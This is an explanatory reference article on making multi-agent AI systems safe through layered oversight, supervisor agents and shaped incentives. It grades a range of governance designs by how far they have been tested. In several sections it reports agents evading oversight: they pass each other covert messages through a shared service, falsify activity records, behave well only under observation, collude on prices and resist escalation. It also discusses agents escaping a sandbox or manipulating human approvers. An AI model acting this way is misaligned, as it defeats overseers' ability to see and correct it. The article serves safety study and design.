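# Nested governance and emergent coordination as ways to make multi-agent AI systems safe: the proposals and the evidence for them

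## What nested governance and emergent coordination are

Nested governance and emergent coordination are two approaches to making groups of interacting AI agents safe. Under nested governance, people arrange oversight in layers, with each layer of rules or supervisors governing the one below it. Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that arises from the agents' own interactions, without a central controller. Proposals that rely on it try to set up those interactions so that the group behaves well. Most designs of both kinds have not been built.

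Researchers study nested governance and emergent coordination because safety does not reliably carry over from single agents to groups. A safety property *composes* if a whole system has it whenever every part has it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, that individually safe agents do not necessarily compose into a safe system. Mathematical proofs support the same conclusion.

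### Agents and groups of agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result, and plans again. Ordinary software runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions, and can hold an action back until a person approves it. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

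A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge, either by exchanging messages or through something they share, such as a file or a public price list. Copies of one model count as separate agents if each runs with its own context, meaning its own instructions and history.

A manufacturer that buys parts might use one agent to watch stock levels, another to collect quotes and bargain, and a third to place orders and pay. Each supplier might run a sales agent that quotes prices and promises delivery dates. According to Reid and colleagues, Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, though as of August 2026 people still negotiated for the suppliers.

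Businesses still rarely connected agents deliberately at that point. The marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that Reid and colleagues consulted often had many agents but seldom joined them into one system. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent hands pieces of a task to others. AI developers run much larger systems. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, in September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents solved it in about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second, far more than a human supervisor could read.

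### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. Reid and colleagues draw on this taxonomy.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. For example, if the manufacturer's stock agent reports that bolts are running low and two other agents each treat the report as an instruction to buy, the company ends up with twice the bolts it needs. Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,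 compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The model is old and the trial small, so the failure rate means little today. But other agents can fail in the same way when they follow different conventions, even if each convention works among agents who share it.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. In a shortage, purchasing agents could similarly book more of a supplier's capacity than their companies need and cancel late, leaving machines idle while some buyers go without. Better obedience to owners would not solve the problem, because every agent here has already done what its owner asked.

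Collusion is cooperation that harms others. Suppose each supplier's sales agent learns that rivals match any price cut within minutes. They all stop cutting prices, and the manufacturer pays more, although no agent has messaged another. Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms (simpler programs than today's agents) around 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an early version of a study by Assad and co-authors that found margins rose 28% where two stations competed. Reid and colleagues, citing the version published in 2024, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations. The evidence comes from prices and margins, since the algorithms had no channel for making an agreement. A supplier also has little reason to look for collusion involving its own agents, because it profits from it.

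The distinction helps predict failures as well as diagnose them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating, whereas more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. They also allow for failures that have little to do with goals, such as one agent's mistake passing unchecked through a chain of others.

### Who can enforce a rule

A company can enforce its rules for purchasing agents only on agents under its authority. Reid and colleagues therefore divide deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

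Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If the manufacturer's agents deal only with each other and with human suppliers, the manufacturer can set all their permissions, read all their records and switch any of them off.

Federated governance begins when several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed terms. The manufacturer and its suppliers might trade through an online marketplace. Each firm still governs only its own agents. The marketplace operator enforces the common terms and can reject badly formed messages, suspend a trader, or impose a delay before a large order becomes final. Without an operator, the firms have to enforce the terms jointly, by contract. In either case, the manufacturer can inspect a supplier's agent only if the terms allow it.

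In open environments, the parties have no common terms. If the manufacturer's agent finds an unknown seller on the internet, the manufacturer can restrict its own agent but cannot make the seller's agent identify itself, keep records or stop. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as possibly hostile. Any order comes from polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities adopt shared standards and no single body is in charge. For instance, firms might agree on a way for agents to prove whom they work for, but such standards bind only those who choose to adopt them.

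A company can change tier without noticing or changing anything itself. If a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent and doesn't tell the manufacturer, the manufacturer's system now contains an agent that the manufacturer does not control.

### Oversight in layers

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew up eight design principles for communities that manage a shared resource. The last, "nested enterprises", calls for governance in several layers. *Governance by Design* (2026) applies her principles to societies of AI agents.

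*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a hierarchy of four layers of rules, modelled on corporate compliance rules. Global rules bind every agent, and narrower ones apply to a particular workflow or to one agent's role. An action is allowed only if it satisfies every layer that applies, and a narrow rule can add to a broad one but never override it. At the manufacturer, a company-wide rule might forbid payments to any account outside the supplier register. The purchasing department could add that orders above a certain sum need two quotes, and the bargaining agent's own rules might let it agree a price but not place the order.

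Layers can also consist of supervisor agents, which are AI agents that check, approve or stop the actions of other agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes systems in which such agents sit between human operators and worker agents, flag anomalies, and suspend the work when a threshold is crossed. The arrangement is nested when something also governs the supervisor. For example, one agent could check the manufacturer's orders, a second could recheck a sample of the first agent's approvals, and a purchasing manager could oversee both. The first agent alone would be plain supervision.

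Adding layers helps less if the layers fail together. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* notes that a supervisor built on the same model as its workers can share their biases. This is an example of correlated failure, in which several agents or supervisors go wrong at once because they share a model, context or environment. Using different models reduces the problem but does not remove it. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

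Nesting also needs an authority at the top. Under singular governance this is the organisation itself, and in a marketplace it can be the operator. An open environment has no such authority, which is one reason for interest in coordination that does not need one.

### Coordination without a controller

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten agents each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another. When Riedl gave each agent a distinct character and told it to think about what the others might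 do, the agents settled into complementary roles that nobody had assigned.

With plain instructions, interaction alone still made the agents' guesses depend on one another in measurable ways, but this dependence did little to bring the group towards its target.

Emergent coordination can be harmful as well as good, and the sales agents whose prices drift upwards together are an example of it. When agents adapt to what other agents do, the result can be coordination that designers want or coordination that nobody intended. A proposal to rely on emergent coordination is therefore about the conditions under which agents interact, namely their instructions, the rewards and penalties they face, and what they can learn about each other's past conduct. Its designers have to show that those conditions favour the coordination they want.

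### Two ends of a range

Most real systems combine nested governance with emergent coordination. The manufacturer could impose a budget and a supervisor for payments, but let its bargaining agents decide among themselves who deals with each supplier.

OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem also combined central direction with self-organisation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts how staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate. They gave the groups different versions of the problem, with some seeking a proof and others a disproof. Later they moved agents from other problems and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. The account describes this steering in some detail but barely covers how work was divided within the groups, so it is difficult to judge how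 much of the success came from self-organisation.

Layers of authority can emerge among agents without anyone imposing them, but this apparent governance can serve its members badly. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) reports ten simulations with 30 agents each. An agent could stay independent and bear a fixed cost alone, or join a group, share the cost and hand its decisions to the group's leader. Leaders could enrich themselves at members' expense, and members could leave. Several centres of power formed repeatedly, but they did not last. Authority became concentrated, leaders exploited members, members left, and new groups formed. When faced with the same decisions, agents running on the larger of two OpenAI models began exploiting members more often than agents running on the smaller one. The set-up rewarded exploitation, so agents might not behave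 this way under other incentives.

### Grades of testing

There are many designs of every kind but few trials, so this reference grades designs by how far they have been tested. A proposal is untested if nobody has compared it with a baseline in a trial it could have failed. The baseline is usually the same group of agents without the design. The five grades below are this reference's own, not an established standard, and the example for them is a supervisor agent for the manufacturer's orders.

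1. Described only: someone has written down how the supervisor would work.
2. Analysed in a mathematical model: someone has proved, for instance, that two supervisors together miss very few bad orders, provided that their errors are independent.
3. Tried with real models against a baseline: researchers have run the same orders with and without the supervisor and counted the bad ones that got through.
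4. Tested by outsiders under attack and at scale: people with no stake in the design have tried to slip bad orders past it, with as many agents running as there would be in practice.
5. Monitored in use: the company runs the supervisor on real orders and keeps a record of its failures.

Designs in the first two grades count as untested. A correct proof can still leave open whether real agents meet its assumptions, and the second grade's assumption of independent errors fails when failures are correlated. Some proposals cannot yet move beyond the first grade for practical reasons. Reid and colleagues, for example, discuss monitoring whole populations of agents in open environments but note that the infrastructure to do it does not exist.

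A design can also reach real use without passing through the grades in between. OpenAI ran and monitored its agents at very large scale, but reports no comparison run without the steering from above. It could also use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to confirm the agents' answer regardless of what had happened inside the group. The manufacturer lacks this advantage because no such program can certify that a purchasing agent made an honest deal.

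## Designs for nested governance

Nested governance is meant to address the problem that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes this problem and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. A design for nested governance has to send the important actions to people and handle the rest without their review.

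### From a proposed action to a human decision

Suppose one of the manufacturer's agents proposes to pay a supplier. Ordinary software holds the payment and applies fixed rules, such as requiring the account to be in the supplier register and the sum to be under a limit. The software releases the payment if it passes and flags it if the rules cannot settle the matter. A supervisor agent then looks at the facts surrounding the flagged action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated checks and keep human review for actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or that the agents are unsure about.

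Whoever receives an escalated case needs to know why it was escalated. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy of medical agents modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent gives a case a risk rating, a confidence score between 0 and 1, written reasoning, and a yes-or-no recommendation to escalate. A single yes can start an escalation, though the tier above can send the case back with comments. Low confidence did not reliably predict when agents would ask for a human, and requests often came from agents with high confidence. Requests made with confidence above 0.9 usually involved cases that the system rated as high or critical risk.

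*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent may itself have to judge when to escalate. This gives the agent some control over its own supervision. Rules limit that control when they flag certain actions regardless of the agent's judgment.

Lower layers refer cases to higher layers, which delegate authority back to them. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each step of delegation, so that an agent receives only what its task requires, and checking them again at every sensitive action. Shutting down a supervisor also has to stop the agents it launched, or they will keep running unsupervised.

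A nested design has to restrict who may edit its rules, because a spending limit does little if the agent it binds, or that agent's supervisor, can raise it. *Think Before You Act* arranges rules in a hierarchy that determines which one wins in a conflict, but not who may edit them. The narrowest layer holds situational rules for events such as audits and security incidents.

Humans therefore write the broadest rules, decide the cases that reach the top, and check whether the supervisors work well. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the power to stop agents and roll back their actions, since a reviewer who can only approve has little control. They also suggest keeping some decisions for people to make unaided, so that reviewers don't lose the skill they need to judge the agents' work.

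### The load on one human

As an illustration, suppose a system has 10,000 agents, about as many as OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and each supervisor has ten subordinates. The system would need 1,000 AI supervisors over the working agents, 100 over those supervisors, ten over the 100, and one human over the ten. Suppose also that fixed rules flag 100,000 actions a day and each layer settles 90% of what reaches it.

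| Layer | Supervisors | Cases received | Cases settled | Cases passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest AI layer | 1,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Middle AI layer | 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Top AI layer | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Human | 1 | 100 | 100 | – |

The human receives *F*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> cases, where *F* is the number of flagged actions, *p* is the share that each layer settles, and *k* is the number of AI layers. If each layer settles 90% of the cases it receives, three layers reduce 100,000 flagged actions to 100. At five minutes a case, the human can review those 100 in a little over eight hours, while reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 8,300 hours. If the numbers of agents and flagged actions grew tenfold, adding a fourth layer would keep the human's load at 100 cases.

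A small drop in *p* undoes much of this. If each layer settles 80% of cases, the human receives 800 a day, which is about 67 hours of work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When cases exceed that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise reviewers are likely to cope by approving cases faster, and eventually by reflex.

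The AI supervisors can also settle cases wrongly. In the example they decide 99,900 cases a day, so an error rate of 1% would mean 999 wrong decisions a day that no human sees. If the human rechecked 100 of the settled cases at random, the human's workload would double and the check would find about one error. Planting known bad cases takes less work as a way to measure how many the supervisors miss. Reid and colleagues recommend it for testing human reviewers, and it would work for AI ones.

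Dividing agents among supervisors who filter individual actions can also miss the group failures that make multi-agent systems hard to govern. Suppose 200 purchasing agents in different branches of the hierarchy each order slightly too much from the same supplier. Each order looks reasonable to the supervisor who sees it. Perhaps only the human at the top is in a position to see all the orders, and that person receives only the cases that someone flagged.

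### A trial of tiers

Kim and colleagues compared their medical hierarchy with single models and other multi-agent setups on five sets of safety questions. It did best on four, though the gains were modest. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hierarchy scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, against 57.1% for the best alternative. On prompts that doctors and others had written to provoke bad answers, it scored 64.6% against 60.6%, a gap about as large as the reported uncertainty.

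The more useful findings concern the lowest tier. Removing it hurt safety most, while removing the highest tier hurt safety least. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting the weakest there made the system less safe. This makes sense because higher tiers never review a dangerous case that the lowest tier clears, though it runs against the habit of keeping the best judges for the top. Using the strongest models in the lowest tier could be expensive for a large fleet, since that tier contains 1,000 of the 1,110 AI supervisors in the workload example.

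Kim and colleagues also planted agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the share of these agents rose, but stayed above that of two rival multi-agent systems. The hierarchy therefore reaches the third grade of testing, since it was tested with real models and compared with a baseline. However, the models are now old, and the agents answered medical questions one at a time, which is a different task from supervising a fleet that acts in parallel.

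### Meta-governance

In *Meta-Governance Architectures for Multi-Agent System Safety, Alignment, Governance, and Security*, Joshi, Shukla and colleagues propose meta-governance, in which specialised agents monitor a fleet of working agents and intervene when something goes wrong. The main problem they target is that an attack can spread between agents faster than people can respond.

Joshi and Shukla's *Governance- and Security-by-Design* describes seven kinds of governance agent. Alignment monitors look for drifting goals, and constraint enforcers enforce hard limits on behaviour. Security auditors check for vulnerabilities, and fairness auditors check for discrimination. Transparency agents explain decisions and flag those too opaque to explain, while iteration guardians watch for work that gets worse as agents keep revising it. A coordinator above the other six resolves disagreements and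 decides what people need to see.

One of these parts, the iteration guardian, counts security vulnerabilities after each round of code revision and requires a human review if the count has grown by more than 15% since the previous round. When GPT-4 revised code repeatedly without guardians, the number of vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. With guardians, the average rise was 4.2% over ten rounds.

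The coordinator uses a mathematical model in which security, efficiency and functionality change over time and affect one another, with a matrix recording these effects. For code generation, the entries linking functionality to security and to efficiency were −0.09 and −0.17, meaning that adding features tended to make both worse. The coordinator keeps re-estimating the matrix and shifts weight between the goals to stop any of them being sacrificed. People calibrate the thresholds from time to time, but in the meantime the coordinator, an AI agent, sets the balance between safety and the other goals. This gives it a lot of authority, given that the design provides little supervision of it.

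Joshi and Shukla report three deployments with industry partners, in healthcare, finance and law. Safety incidents fell by 35% to 45% compared with systems under conventional outside monitoring, and about 2.4% of decisions needed intervention or human review. The results table gives the reductions only as percentages, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. A 40% fall could mean three incidents instead of five, or 300 instead of 500.

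The wider claims for meta-governance are stronger and harder to assess. *Meta-Governance Architectures* reports "deployment scenarios" with more than 100 working agents, complete compliance with safety-critical policies, and over 90% of decisions handled automatically. The last figure resembles the 90% in the workload example, but it measures how many decisions needed no human, not how many were right. Complete compliance doesn't establish safety either, because an agent can comply with every written policy and still do something harmful that no policy covers.

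*Meta-Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (Joshi, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tests a later version of the system in simulation, with 16 governance agents and fleets of up to 1,000 working agents. The system detected over 97% of attacks of five types. At a 97% detection rate, an attacker who can try 1,000 times gets through about 30 times. Attackers may also target the governance agents themselves, which Joshi and Shukla acknowledge remains understudied. Their longest deployment lasted six months. The designers have compared parts of the design with a baseline, but outsiders have not yet tried to break the whole system.

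### The Alignment Flywheel

In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose moving the safety judgement into a separate component that people can patch. A model's tendency to behave acceptably usually lies in its trained parameters, so developers may have to retrain or withdraw the whole model to correct one narrow fault.

In their design, a Proposer suggests actions, a Safety Oracle scores them, and an Enforcement layer determines what happens. Their running example is a hospital's AI assistant that receives a message from a patient who feels dizzy after starting a new medicine. The Proposer drafts a reassuring reply and suggests no clinical review. The Oracle returns a safety score for the draft and a measure of its own uncertainty. The system then adds a second measure of uncertainty, based on how thoroughly auditors have checked this type of case.

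If either uncertainty is too high, the Enforcement layer holds the reply and sends the case for audit, whatever the safety score. If both are low enough, it releases safe replies and either blocks unsafe ones or returns them for revision. If the Oracle takes too long to answer, high-risk actions stop, while low-risk ones may go ahead but are logged for later review. The second measure of uncertainty is probably the best idea in the design, because a checker can be confidently wrong about a type of case that nobody has tested, and its own confidence score won't reveal the error.

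Five teams, made up of agents, people or both, govern the Oracle:

- The red team searches for unsafe proposals that the Oracle scores as safe.
- The verification team checks these against written norms.
- The triage team sets priorities and groups confirmed faults into families.
- The refinement team writes and packages the corrections.
- The blue team monitors the system in use and tells the red team where to look.

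Corrections go out in batches. The system accepts a batch only if it has a valid signature, includes evidence that it breaks nothing else, and follows on from the installed version. Operators try each batch on a small part of the fleet first and can return to the old version. In low-risk settings, people handle only exceptions. In medium-risk settings they approve batches, and in high-risk settings they review serious cases individually and sign every batch. This design specifies who may change the rules much more clearly than meta-governance does.

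Malomgré and Simoens ran two demonstrations. One used a learned safety score over a grid of 8,000 points in three-dimensional space. The score initially favoured 4,927 points wrongly and 783 correctly. Twelve rounds of patches removed all the faulty points and kept all 783 good ones. With a simpler way of choosing patches, the repair was still unfinished after 25 rounds. This demonstration had no Proposer, so it tested only the repair process.

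The other demonstration used 15 invented patient messages, with a simple scoring procedure in place of the Oracle. At first the system allowed six replies and escalated nine. After two batches of corrections it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. Because it faced the same 15 messages each time, the result provides little evidence of how it would handle new ones. The fall to zero escalations is not necessarily an improvement either, since corrections can include changes to the thresholds, and careless changes could also end escalations by letting doubtful cases through. The signature is supposed to prevent this, but in a sample batch from the grid demonstration the signature field contains only the text "regression-verified".

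The demonstrations show that the parts can work together, which is all that Malomgré and Simoens claim for them. They say the demonstrations do not establish production safety or clinical validity, and they leave the cost of human review and how determined attackers would respond to later work. By this report's grades, the Flywheel is still untested, because nobody has compared real agents with and without it. It also judges one proposed course of action at a time, so two orders for the same bolts could each pass unless someone has arranged for the Oracle to receive both.

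### An assurance layer that can repeat

Qinghua Lu, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio offer a broader architecture in *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026), responding to a series of incidents that year. In one, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but used a shared software service to leave each other messages. Staff noticed some of this activity in May but did not grasp its importance until July. Lu and Bengio conclude that such failures involve several layers at once, from the model's aims to the permissions and monitoring around it, and that a remedy has to cover them all.

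In their architecture, humans set the goals, limits, harms to avoid, acceptable levels of risk and decisions that need human approval. One component collects this information and facts about the environment. The scaffold, the software that turns a goal into a plan, proposes actions. The harness controls access to information, tools and networks. Before an action with serious consequences, supervisory models and independent checks provide evidence about its likely effects, whether anyone authorised it, and whether its target is what the agent takes it to be. The harness can then permit the action, add controls, ask for another plan, refer the decision to a human, or fall back on a safer option.

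A separate monitor guards against agents that behave well only when they detect supervision. It receives copies of actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, and it never queries the agent or writes anywhere the agent can read. It reports to a human or an outside control by another route. The separation matters because some of OpenAI's agents had worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run.

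The same architecture can be applied repeatedly, so that an agent and its safeguards become a component of a larger system with safeguards of its own. The manufacturer might put an assurance layer around each purchasing agent and another around the whole purchasing department. The outer layer could compare total orders with total needs and catch the duplicate bolts. This is a more promising response to group failures than escalating individual cases, but only if someone designs the outer checks to examine the group, and Lu and Bengio don't specify those checks.

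For the supervisory model, they favour Scientist AI, a proposal built around a Predictor that would estimate the consequences of actions without pursuing any goal. If an agent was about to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch would fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and other software would compare these with set limits. Training would reward accurate estimates and ignore their effects on the world, so that the Predictor had no incentive to manipulate anyone. Training data would also record claims as claims, so a company's assurance that its product is safe would be evidence only that the company said so.

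Lu and Bengio report no trial of the architecture, so it belongs in the first grade. They also do not explain how the harness should weigh a reassuring forecast against an alarming report from the monitor, which could matter a great deal in practice.

### Supervisors with the same faults

Every design above relies on supervisors noticing the working agents' mistakes. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* argues that supervisors may be poorly placed to do this. A supervisor built on the same model as the workers shares their biases, and any supervisor can be drawn into the workers' feedback loops because it reads what they write. Supervisors may also start to agree with one another, so that they all fail together or even collude.

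Agents with different roles can still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. Kim and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for every agent when they removed tiers from their medical hierarchy one by one. The tiers still helped, so a second check by the same model can catch some mistakes, but it is less likely to catch one that the model makes every time.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* answers its own objection with three requirements: different kinds of oversight signal, more than one path of observation, and authority divided among supervisors. At the manufacturer, one supervisor could read the agents' reasoning while another program compared payments with bank records, a check that would not depend on the agents' own account of what they had done. A supervisor that approves orders should not be able to change the approval rules. For agents that vote, Reid and colleagues also suggest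 hiding the others' answers from each agent until it has given its own.

Using different models may not be enough on its own. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called AI Village, in which agents from several companies were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on different models but trusted the same files. A supervisor reading those files would have seen the same false evidence, which supports the case for separate paths of observation.

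The existing designs meet these requirements to different degrees. The Flywheel separates the Oracle from the Proposer and allows different suppliers to provide them. Lu and Bengio go further, calling for a supervisory model with a different kind of training and a monitor outside the agent's reach. Meta-governance divides the work among specialists, but the specialists can still share a model. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* does not test its reply and leaves experiments on its proposal, Institutional AI, to later work.

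Diverse supervisors also require more human attention, because they will disagree more often and someone has to resolve the disagreements. If these disagreements lowered the share of cases each layer settles from 90% to 80%, the human in the workload example would face 800 cases a day instead of 100. A designer could bring that number back down by letting supervisors overrule one another, but this would risk losing the warnings that made diversity useful.

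## Designs for coordination without a central controller

When supervisors in a hierarchy disagree, the dispute goes up a layer, and the person at the top has limited time. Designs without a central controller try to let agents settle more among themselves. Each agent responds to what it can observe nearby, such as a price or a shared file, and the designers hope these responses will produce sensible group behaviour. People still exert some control by setting the conditions under which the agents interact.

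### Prices, reputation, conventions and traces

Prices can coordinate agents that know nothing about each other's business. If steel runs short, sellers raise their prices, and a manufacturer's purchasing agent might switch to aluminium brackets. That leaves more steel for buyers who have no substitute, even though no agent knows who they all are. *Homo Agenticus* applies to AI agents the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is held by the people doing the work and is hard for a central planner to collect. But prices leave out costs that buyers impose on others without paying for them. If quotes are free, purchasing agents might send a supplier thousands of requests, and the supplier bears the cost of answering them.

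In a reputation system, an agent's conduct affects its future business. After a delivery, the purchasing agent records whether the bolts arrived on time and were strong enough. Other buyers' agents read the record and may order elsewhere if it is poor. The system fails if a dishonest seller can return under a new name or write its own reviews. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they pass on and summarise others' opinions.

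Conventions spread because agents benefit from matching each other. Suppose some sales agents quote bolts by the hundred and others by the box. Agents that use the same unit as their partners make fewer mistaken orders, so one unit spreads until newcomers have little choice but to adopt it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that punishments, rewards and damage to reputation can sustain such an unwritten norm.

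Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that owners authorise the deals their agents make, but not the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. Inspecting each agent might not reveal where those terms come from, since groups in one of Baronchelli's experiments could develop a strong preference that no agent showed on its own.

Agents can also coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment, as ants do when they follow scent trails. One of the manufacturer's agents might record in a shared file that it has ordered 2,000 bolts. The next agent reads the entry and orders none, without the two exchanging messages. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), Baronchelli describes agents that needed no commander because they could read each other's discoveries on a shared message board.

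Traces persist, so false ones can do lasting damage. In AI Village, for example, an empty file misled four agents. Agents also increasingly use tools that other agents made. According to Reid and colleagues, the share of public servers offering tools to agents that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

### The case for shaping the environment

All four channels can reward bad conduct as easily as good. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the ten that carry on come home with a catch, which gives more captains a reason to ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face similar choices in places with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations.

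Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent individually. Even if aligned agents did form an aligned group, any real environment would also contain agents with different values or none. Bariach and Law still consider safe models essential, but they want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

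In a shortage, a purchasing agent that books only the capacity its company needs may lose out to rivals that book too much and cancel late. The company then has a reason to replace it with an agent that does the same. A cancellation fee would make overbooking unprofitable by changing the environment, without changing any agent.

The fable assumes that success spreads, either because captains copy the winners or because the losers go out of business. Owners who value restraint might keep a restrained agent despite its losses, which would weaken the pressure against restraint. How much the restraint of most agents helps also depends on the kind of harm. If ten buyers in a hundred overbook, the restraint of the other ninety still limits the shortage, but a single agent that releases a computer worm could cause a disaster. Fees and reputations do little to stop an agent that is indifferent to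 them, so actions that dangerous still need hard barriers.

One way to test the argument would be to add a few unrestrained agents to a population, with and without new incentives, and see whether restraint persists. If it persisted equally well in both cases, shaping the environment would have made no difference. The closest evidence that Reid and colleagues cite comes from debates between agents, in which one persuasive adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. That result is little evidence about whether better incentives would help.

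### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by five researchers at Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed plan for a shared environment. The researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that together can do what none of them can do alone. Most safety methods assume instead that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

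In their example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. This arrangement saves money because frontier models are too expensive for many routine tasks that cheaper specialists can do. Common protocols make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. A better program for assigning tasks could then make the network much more capable quite suddenly, without any change to its agents.

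A group of AI agents could become more capable than any of its members without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems that no single member could solve, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They worry most about networks that nobody set out to build. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents were not such a network, because staff assembled and steered them.

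Some of the evidence for the hypothesis is dated. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could not reliably handle software tasks that take people more than about three hours, but single models have improved greatly since. As they improve further, there is less reason to expect a network to reach general intelligence first. The argument from cost is less affected, because companies may keep using cheap specialists even when one model could do everything. The proposed safeguards would also be useful if AGI arrived as a single system and then began interacting with other systems.

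### A sandboxed economy

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a sandbox, a market separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. A completely sealed market would be safest but of little use, so they favour a permeable one in which operators define and monitor every route in or out. The manufacturer's agent could bargain freely inside, but outside data would reach it only through approved gateways, and a person might have to approve a payment before real money moved.

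They call this the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible escape route. Human approval may not prevent leakage, since a capable group of agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people giving it.

Because no single safeguard is likely to be enough, the design has 27 of them in four layers.

| Layer | Safeguards |
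|---|---|
| Market design | Insulation from the outside world; rewards for safe conduct and charges for harm; tamper-proof records; circuit breakers; verified identity; reputation and bonds; smart contracts; limits on access by role; removal of hidden attacks from shared data; controls on runaway growth in capability |
| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to attack; reliable shutdown; a separate sandbox for each agent; alignment; interpretability; defences against malicious prompts |
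| Monitoring and oversight | Real-time tracking of risks to the whole market; independent human overseers; detection of emerging AGI; continuous adversarial testing; tools for investigating failures |
| Regulation | Legal liability; standards; insurance; measures against monopoly; international coordination; protection of central infrastructure from capture |

An order for bolts would pass through many of these mechanisms. The manufacturer first registers its agent under a cryptographic identity tied to the company, and the agent's declared role as a buyer determines which tools and data it can use. Before accepting a large order, the supplier's agent deposits a bond. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, pays the supplier once it receives confirmation of delivery. For work that is harder to check, such as a market analysis, an AI judge decides whether the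 result meets the terms. If an independent AI overseer finds that the supplier's agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the buyer or an insurance pool.

The size of bond needed to deter cheating depends on the gain from cheating and the chance of getting caught. Suppose the supplier gains $1,000 by shipping weak bolts, keeps the gain even if caught, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. Cheating then loses money on average only if the bond exceeds $10,000. *AME* (2026) simulated bonds and random 10% audits in a market for contributions to AI systems. After 500 rounds, the honesty rate among 100 learning agents was about 89%, with large variation. Those agents were not language models, so the result illustrates the mechanism but may not predict how purchasing agents would behave.

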